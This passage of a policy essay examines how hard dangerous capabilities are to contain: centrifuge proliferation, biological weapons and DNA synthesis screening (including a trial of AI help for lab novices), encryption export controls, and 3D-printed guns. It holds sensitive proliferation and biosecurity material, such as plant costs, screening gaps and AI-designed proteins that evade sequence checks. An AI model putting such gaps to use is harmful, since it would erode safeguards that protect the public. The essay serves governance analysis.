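Urenco was a gatekeeper with every reason to keep its technology secret, but secrecy is a weakest-link good, and one employee was enough to break it. The leak also created a new supplier who didn't share the original suppliers' interests. Export rules among the original suppliers do little about this, because the new supplier isn't part of their agreement. In response, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt strict export controls and make private proliferation a crime. Wood and colleagues consider it important but hard for poor countries to carry out. Urenco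 itself suffered little. Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons*, a magazine article, criticized American energy companies for inviting Urenco to build a plant in New Mexico while Khan was under house arrest.

Not all of Khan's customers got what they paid for, however. Libya never enriched uranium for a bomb. Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme, and most of the equipment went to America.

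### Kemp's challenge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks better security at Urenco would have done little in the long run to stop the centrifuge from spreading, although the Khan affair suggests it might have helped. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

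Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", in Kemp's words as reported by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He thinks many or most developing countries could now assemble such resources. The basic machine dates from the 1960s and has not become harder to make, while ordinary engineering has improved everywhere. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. In an interview, MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

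If that is right, a shortage of technology cannot explain why only nine states have the bomb. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but built no weapons. Kemp thinks most such countries are content to have the option. They would rather keep good economic and security relations with the United States and others than own a bomb they have no pressing need for, and many believe that responsible countries do without one. He therefore wants governments to focus on weakening states' motives for seeking nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the bomb a source of shame instead of status. He was most worried about isolated states, such as North Korea, and states that feel their survival is at stake.

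North Korea is also an example of how import controls can fail. In an earlier interview with MIT News, Kemp described evidence from public sources that the country may have learned to make its own centrifuges and related equipment. If so, import controls would neither stop the programme nor help outsiders to follow it.

This is a strong argument that export controls alone cannot keep the number of nuclear states at nine, but the difficulty of enrichment may still matter. Kemp's twenty countries all tried to develop centrifuges, so his sample leaves out any government that never started because of the likely cost. Means and motives also affect each other. A leader who only mildly wants a bomb may give up if it requires a ten-year secret programme with a good chance of exposure, but might go ahead if somebody were selling finished enrichment plants. If such a leader gives up, both the controls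 and the weak motive explain why the country has no bomb.

### What supply controls still do

Kemp would keep the controls. He thinks they help to stop high-performance centrifuges from spreading and to block other routes to the bomb, and that they can add to the difficulties of states that already run research badly. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back.

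According to Peter Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely favourable response by a former British ambassador to the IAEA, Kemp also accepts that controls delay a government, because it has to develop the machines itself and fix every fault. Iran got its first blueprints in 1987 and did not test its first complete group of linked centrifuges until 2006, even with Khan's help. Part of that delay was political, because Iran temporarily suspended enrichment during negotiations. Still, the nineteen years gave other governments a long time to negotiate, impose sanctions or wait for a change of leadership.

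Delay is worth more if somebody notices the programme, but centrifuge programmes are especially hard to notice. A centrifuge plant looks like any other industrial building, uses little electricity and leaks almost nothing. Wood and colleagues consider it impractical to find one from a distance without already knowing where it is. Iran's programme stayed secret for more than 15 years until sources outside government exposed it in August 2002. So governments can't rely on finding a secret plant early, although a long programme gives more people the chance to reveal it.

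Jenkins is more optimistic about the treaty as a whole. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. This count holds only if it excludes North Korea, which joined the treaty, cheated, withdrew and built a bomb. Even with North Korea included, the record is better than many people expected in 1970. Jenkins attributes this record mainly to the members' belief that the treaty makes them safer, which supports Kemp's view of motives.

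The best reply to Kemp is that a private group would find a centrifuge plant much harder to build and run than a state would. He concludes that the centrifuge is within reach of nearly all *states*, and claims much less about private groups. A state can pay a team for ten years, obtain uranium and keep its own police away from the building. A private group would have to pay the team and obtain the uranium while hiding from the police. Many people could afford the twenty million dollars a plant costs, but they would also need an organisation able to make it work. Libya failed even with a government's money and parts from Khan.

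A terrorist group would therefore be more likely to steal or buy material that a state had already made. Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated in 2006 that such a project would cost about $5.4 million, including the uranium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Selden, from the Nth Country Experiment, also thought that a group with great technical skill and ample resources could do it. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that terrorists are interested enough to pay for it. Al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. If Zimmerman and Lewis are even roughly right, guarding existing stocks is far more important for stopping terrorists than controlling centrifuge parts.

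Even if Kemp is right about every country, there are fewer than 200 possible nuclear powers, far fewer than in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. People who hope to control AI chips find enriched uranium an attractive model because of the gap between what governments and everyone else can do.

### Losing sight of the material

Events in Iran since June 2025 show how much the system depends on inspectors knowing where the material is. That month Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

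On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Further attacks hit nuclear facilities in a new war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

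Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium is also unaccounted for. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had been unable to track it for a year and a half. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but would fully resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

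The attacks may well have set Iran back by years, since uranium at 60% still needs some further enrichment to reach the usual weapons grade. But they destroyed machines, which a determined state can replace, according to Kemp. Afterward, inspectors also lost reliable information about the material, which is harder to make. If Iran has a small working enrichment plant somewhere, the inspectors might not find out in time.

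The dispute has also made it harder for the treaty's members to agree. In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a major reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The five recognised nuclear powers, which otherwise agreed on little, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their own weapons. Members still expressed general support for the treaty, and its obligations don't depend on a conference document. But little has happened since 2008 to reduce the sense of unfairness that Wood and colleagues described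 that year.

Motives may be shifting as well. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at SIPRI, told DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. SIPRI's researchers see a trend of more governments relying on nuclear weapons for their defence. Relying on an ally's weapons is different from building one's own, and may even make doing so less attractive. But Sweden is one of the countries that Kemp named as having developed the centrifuge and stopped there. If such countries lost confidence in their allies, export controls would do little to stop them from building weapons.

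## Biological weapons: control through skill and supplies

Governments can guard enriched uranium because hardly anyone else has any, but they can't guard germs the same way. Many dangerous microbes live in soil, animals or sick people, and the equipment for growing them is much the same as the equipment for making vaccines or beer. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspectors. The IAEA's method of counting kilograms would not help such inspectors much, because a small sample of microbes can be grown into a large stock.

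Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. These were the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempt in the 1990s and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. If material were the only obstacle, such attacks would probably be more common. Perhaps very few people want to carry one out, but the cult very much wanted to and still failed, so there must also be a barrier that has little to do with material.

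### Skill that texts do not carry

*Tacit knowledge* is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice rather than from texts. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can, so it spreads mainly when people who have it move or work alongside others.

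*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Edward Teller recalled that fellow physicist Eugene Wigner advised him not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

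MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, in an important but qualified sense. If all design work stopped, and the designers retired without training successors, a later government would have to rediscover part of what they knew. This matters because restraint would seem pointless if published knowledge were permanent. The Nth Country Experiment mostly tested explicit knowledge, since nobody built the bomb that its physicists designed, so it is weaker evidence against this conclusion than it seems.

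The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the same idea to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers state programmes as well as Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that a programme needs more skills than any one scientist has, so its success depends heavily on whether the organisation lets its people work together and learn from one another over a long time. Secrecy makes this harder. A programme that hides its work from outsiders usually also hides parts of it from its own staff, who then can't help each other when something goes wrong. If she is right, a ban that fails to stop a weapons programme can still slow it down by forcing it to work in secret.

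### A rich cult and a lone insider

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. After failing to win influence through elections, it set up a weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological agents, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. That year it released botulinum toxin near targets including the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt.

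The cult did better with chemistry. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examined both programmes. It drew partly on long interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit. When the first edition came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said the difference was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

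Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes Aum's failure as a sign that killing large numbers of people with germs is much harder than many had claimed. That seems right for the 1990s, but it rests on one group. Aum was also a cult with a delusional leader, so bad management could explain its failure as much as missing skill does. Ouagrham-Gormley would say that the two are hard to separate. The difficulty of the work protected people in Tokyo for some years, but Bleek found that repeated failure did not make the cult give up. A more patient group might have used those years to learn.

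The anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the investigation, the largest into a biological attack in US history, and concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, according to an official statement in beSpacific's *AP – US: Ivins solely responsible for anthrax attacks*. Investigators traced the spores to a single batch that he had created and maintained, according to the official summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). He died of an overdose in July 2008, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

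If the FBI was right, one trained man did what a rich organisation could not. This is good evidence that skill is the barrier, but it also weakens the case for relying on gatekeepers. The US Army held both the anthrax and the expertise, partly to defend against this kind of attack, and the attack came from inside. The source of the leak at Urenco was also an employee. Research on defences makes the problem worse in one way, by training more people in the relevant skills. Sotos counted almost 180,000 regular authors on genetic techniques, which gives some idea of how many people the skill barrier no longer stops, or may soon not stop.

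### Can AI replace practice?

A chatbot can explain a procedure, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. This is part of the help an experienced colleague gives, so AI might weaken the skill barrier even though it can't do the physical work. Until recently there was little evidence either way. Most studies asked people to plan laboratory work on paper, and the few in a real laboratory were short or had at most ten participants.

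*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

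Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

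The partial results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the danger is roughly proportional to the number of people who can do the work, an increase of that size is unwelcome but far smaller than the hundredfold changes that matter most.

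Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model or other resource, presumably because videos show the hand movements involved.

The skill barrier cannot be assumed to hold. Nine of 153 complete novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. They had a laboratory, a stockroom and no need to hide, all of which a terrorist would lack, and making a harmless virus in a dish is a long way from having a weapon. But if one novice in 17 can get past the barrier under good conditions, it depends heavily on keeping those conditions out of reach.

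In one of the trial's hardest tasks, the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are errors of explicit knowledge, which newer models are likely to make less often. The trial therefore understates what AI can do for a novice now, more than a year later, though it is hard to say by how much. Better models would help less if participants failed mainly because of poor manual skill, but the trial can't cleanly separate the two causes.

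### Buying DNA instead of making it

A surer way to make up for missing skill is to pay someone who has it. A researcher who wants a gene can now send its sequence to a company as a text file and receive the DNA by post. This lowers the skill barrier for everyone, but it also makes the company a gatekeeper, because it can refuse the order.

The companies did not always check their orders carefully. In 2006 journalists from The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted them properly. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Members use software to compare each order with the DNA of dangerous germs and toxins, and they call a match a "sequence of concern".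 They also verify who the customer is and, if the order contains something dangerous, whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. They keep records and report potentially problematic orders to the authorities.

Both checks are necessary because vaccine researchers also need many of the sequences of concern. Neither would have stopped Ivins, who had a legitimate reason to work with anthrax and already had the spores. Screening is aimed at outsiders, such as groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

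Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. China has no national policy on screening, although large Chinese providers such as BGI take part in the consortium. A customer turned away by one company can try another, so screening looks like a weakest-link good, in which the careful companies achieve nothing as long as one careless company is still selling.

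That is too pessimistic, because a would-be attacker doesn't know which company is careless, and a refused order may lead to a police visit. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose two targets for 2030 that rely on this: more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of companies screened, and 90% of those would catch a given order, 72% of all companies would catch it. An attacker who picked a company at random would probably fail at the first attempt, but one who knew which company would let the order through would succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers those might be.

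Competition also discourages screening, because a company that screens has to pay for software and staff and loses some impatient customers to companies that don't. This is probably why major American DNA companies support a law that would require everyone in the market to screen, since they could then be careful without losing business to less careful competitors. Researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

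### The rules at the end of 2026

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for a government to expand screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and regulation of everyone. Britain has guidance, the United States has funding conditions, and the European Union is considering regulation.

The British guidance dates from October 2024 and is voluntary. It asks providers to verify every customer's identity and customers to declare when an order contains a sequence of concern, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, possibly an amendment to existing laws that would make screening compulsory, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

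NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who its customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep its records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch their staff.

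The policy binds university laboratories but does not apply to people without federal money. They carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and they include hobbyists. The hope is that suppliers will find it easier to screen all their customers than to sort them by source of funding. NTI points out that nothing requires suppliers to screen everyone, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen them. Bills in both houses of Congress would close the gap, but neither has passed.

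American rules may still have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to comply to sell to those buyers, so Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This second estimate assumes that the rules cover the whole American market, but the new policy does not.

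The EU's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would go furthest by requiring every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

### Does the screening work?

Most screening software checks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. AI tools can now design proteins that do the same job as a known one with a different sequence, so the software may miss them. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to address this problem. Two robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which exceeded the American framework's standard at the time. The other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, takes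 the results as confirmation that the programs work, but calls for new approaches before AI design improves.

These results are encouraging about the software, but they don't show much about how companies use it. A good program doesn't help if a supplier never runs it, or if an employee approves a flagged order without asking questions. Under the new American policy, NIST is supposed to test both the programs and the suppliers by posing as an adversary. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang [王], 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes several experts. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thinks the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering any. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which help against natural outbreaks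 too, though such defences take a long time to build.

### When the supplier is a machine

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A provider that makes DNA to order sees every order, but the manufacturer of a benchtop synthesiser sees only the sale of the machine, and the buyer can then make many sequences that no outsider checks. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that these machines do not make providers' screening obsolete, but that responsibility for screening may have to extend beyond providers.

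Governments could restrict who may buy the machines, or require manufacturers to build the check into them. The 2024 American framework covered their sale. The new policy also requires verified screening software to authorise each job before a machine runs it, with limited exceptions for offline use. *Closing the implementation gap* recommends built-in screening for the EU too, with more time for older machines, some of which may be too costly to adapt.

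Controlling synthesisers through their manufacturers could work well for new machines, because few private people could build a good one themselves. Older machines are harder to control. Gronvall points out that the American policy covers only newly made devices, not the many that laboratories already own. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require them to. An old synthesiser still needs chemicals and maintenance, and it will eventually wear out, so this gap should shrink with time.

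## Encryption, printed guns and banknotes: control of things that can be copied

Unlike a DNA synthesiser, a computer file does not wear out, and anyone can copy it almost for free. The copy works as well as the original. When a dangerous capability is mostly a file, it seems unrealistic from the start to assume that the necessary input will stay scarce.

Governments have tried to control even things that can be copied. American export rules failed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. By the time officials ordered a website to take down the plans for a printed gun, people had downloaded them 100,000 times. But counterfeit banknotes are rare, even though many homes have had a printer good enough for a crude forgery since the 1990s.

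### Encryption as a munition

*Encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s both parties needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it safely. Armies and banks could arrange this, but strangers usually could not. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of *public-key cryptography*, in which each person shares a public key and keeps a private key secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's public key, but only the private key will unscramble it. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, known as RSA.

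Staff at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications, had already worked out the idea of public-key encryption around 1970 and a version of RSA in 1973. The agency kept both secret until 1997. Nothing seems to have leaked, so restraint worked about as well as it can, but it kept GCHQ only a few years ahead of the public because academics could work out the same mathematics themselves.

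The US government tried to deny other countries strong encryption by classing it as a munition, so anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence, as for missile parts. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing research on encryption might break these rules, but the researchers published anyway.

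According to Johnson's *The Crypto Wars*, an announcement on 5 June 1991 offered a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), first on Peacenet, an online network of political activists, and a few hours later on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards. The software developer Phil Zimmermann had written PGP so that ordinary people could use public-key encryption. Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime* recounts that the Justice Department criminally investigated him for three years because a program on the internet is also available abroad. The department dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

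By then PGP was in use around the world. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which people in other countries could buy, scan and turn back into software. The investigation may have frightened other programmers, but it could not remove the copies people already had.

### Why the limit on key length failed

From 1992, the rules let companies export mass-market software with weak encryption fairly easily, provided its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, while adding almost no work for the user. The limit was supposed to leave foreigners with encryption that the NSA could break but a competitor could not.

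In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine to show how weak even the government's own 56-bit standard had become. The machine cost less than $250,000, tried about 90 billion keys a second and broke a test message in 56 hours. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
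| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 120 billion billion years |

The 40-bit export limit only made sense while the NSA had far more computing power than anyone who might want to steal a credit card number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, at a French research institute, broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in eight days using spare time on his colleagues' computers. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours. Encryption kept weak enough for the NSA to break could now be broken by a student. Export limits on computers had the same problem, because a fixed limit quickly becomes outdated as computers improve.

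The limit also applied only to American companies. The mathematics was public, so firms elsewhere could sell encryption that American firms could not. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, at least 167 of them strong. So the rules protected the NSA's access only to the messages of people who bought American products without looking for stronger ones, which a careful spy or drug trafficker is unlikely to do.

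Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could make many websites and browsers use the weak keys of the 1990s, which their software still supported.

### The spare key and the courts

The Clinton administration also tried to let people have strong encryption while the government kept a spare key. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which manufacturers would build into telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and would give their halves to police who had legal authority to listen. Each call would include data identifying the chip, so that police would know which key they needed.

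In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip, as the computer security podcast Darknet Diaries recounts. A user could send a fake version of the data block that police needed to find the key, and the encryption would still work. Few customers wanted the chip anyway, and criminals had good reason to use PGP instead. According to *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by the privacy group EPIC, documents the group obtained show that the FBI understood this and believed the government would have to make Clipper-type encryption mandatory. Once a free alternative exists, a voluntary control mostly catches people who are not trying to avoid it.

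Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the export rules required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in May 1999. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

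Historians disagree about why the government changed its policy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the spare-key policy ended mainly because industry warned that it would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad. This explanation fits the sequence of events at least as well as the court case does. In 1996 the White House took commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export consumer products with keys of any length after a single review. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

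### Was the spread of encryption a disaster?

In the 1990s Louis Freeh, then FBI director, told a Senate committee that encryption without a spare key would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". People still disagree about whether he was right. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) compares the arguments of the 1990s with those in a new round of the same dispute between technology companies and the police.

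The early evidence was against Freeh. American courts began collecting figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, and until 2012 nobody reported a case in which encryption had kept investigators from reading the messages. But few people encrypted their ordinary conversations in those years. Strong encryption became standard on phones and in messaging services during the 2010s. The figures probably miss part of the harm, because police may not request a wiretap that they expect to be useless. The FBI also admitted in 2018 that its count of nearly 7,800 locked phones it could not open was far too high.

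Police have also gained sources of evidence that hardly existed in 1991, such as records of where a phone has been. And encryption protects far more people than it endangers, since every online payment depends on it. In terms of the three outcomes, encryption has spread and, on the available evidence, the results have been tolerable. This is weak support for letting other capabilities spread, because few of them are mainly protective.

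### Printed guns: many downloads, few crimes

A 3D printer follows a design file to build an object in thin layers, usually of plastic. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his group Defense Distributed published the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires one bullet and uses an ordinary nail as its firing pin. NHPR's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013) reported that people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times.

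On 8 May the US government ordered the group to remove the files, according to *The Liberator*, a page from the V&A, the London museum that owns one of the guns. The State Department was investigating whether Wilson had broken the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which had once covered encryption. Wilson complied, but ABA Journal noted that other people had already posted the files internationally.

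The Liberator was a fragile, single-shot weapon, but later designs are much more practical. Many American designs require the user to print only the frame, which US law treats as the gun, and add an ordinary metal barrel and slide. In 2020 a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun for people in countries that also restrict barrels and slides, and insurgents in Myanmar have used it. *Privately Made Firearms*, from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), describes a November 2021 case in which investigators in Wisconsin searched a convicted felon's basement and found several 3D printers and a working plastic pistol that did not set off an airport metal detector.

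Still, very few of the people who downloaded such files seem to have shot anyone. WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports figures from 20 American cities, collected by Everytown, a gun-control campaign group. Police in those cities recovered a total of 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020, seven years after the Liberator, and 325 in 2024. That is a tenfold rise, but The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) reports that American police seize tens of thousands of guns a year.

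The numbers for all home-made guns are much larger. Police recovered and reported 1,629 of them in 2017, 19,273 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF. These figures include printed guns, guns made from kits, and devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. The figures rose partly because police learned to recognise and report home-made guns, although ATF thinks many recoveries still go unreported. ATF counted 92,702 home-made guns and devices from 2017 to 2023, and connected them with about 1,700 homicide-related offences. Everytown (2026) calculates that they made up 4% of the crime guns that police recovered and traced in those years.

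American criminals rarely need to print guns, because it is usually easier to steal a factory-made one or get someone else to buy one. David Pucino, legal director of another gun-control group, told WUFT that printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. New York City recovered 33 at crime scenes in 2023 and 123 in 2024. In New Zealand, where the law is much stricter than in most of America, police raids in a single week of October 2026 turned up 67 illegal guns and 1,489 printed parts, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). One gun can have many parts, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the low American figures partly reflect a lack of demand. When governments close off easier ways to get a gun, more people turn to printing, which is harder to stop.

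A gun also kills few people at a time, so police can study a rise from 32 to 325 and respond to it. For a capability that could kill thousands in one use, 32 would already have been far too many.

### Kits have sellers

American regulators have had more success with gun kits. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule on kits that buyers can readily turn into a working gun. It required companies selling them to get a licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep records and put serial numbers on the parts, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law covers at least some kits and unfinished frames, but did not decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside it.

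New York police had seized 304 home-made guns by early August 2024, 168 by the same time in 2025, and 199 by 10 August 2026. A police spokesperson said that lawsuits against sellers, shipping restrictions and other enforcement had brought the total down from its peak, but that printed guns were still increasing (Kriegstein, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, 2026). In California, police recovered 37% fewer home-made crime guns in 2025 than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

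Overall gun crime has also fallen, so the rules deserve only part of the credit. But New York's pattern is what one would expect if the rules worked, because courts can fine a company that sells kits, whereas people can print frames themselves from a file and a roll of plastic. National data also show no sign that untraceable guns are taking over. *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (Asher, 2026) found that in 2025 ATF traced more than 80% of the guns that police sent it, the highest share in its data.

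The rule on kits may not last in its present form. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that it violates the constitutional right to bear arms (Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*). The order protects Defense Distributed and all current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, from parts of the rule (TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). Unless a higher court reverses the decision, people may be able to avoid those parts by joining the foundation.

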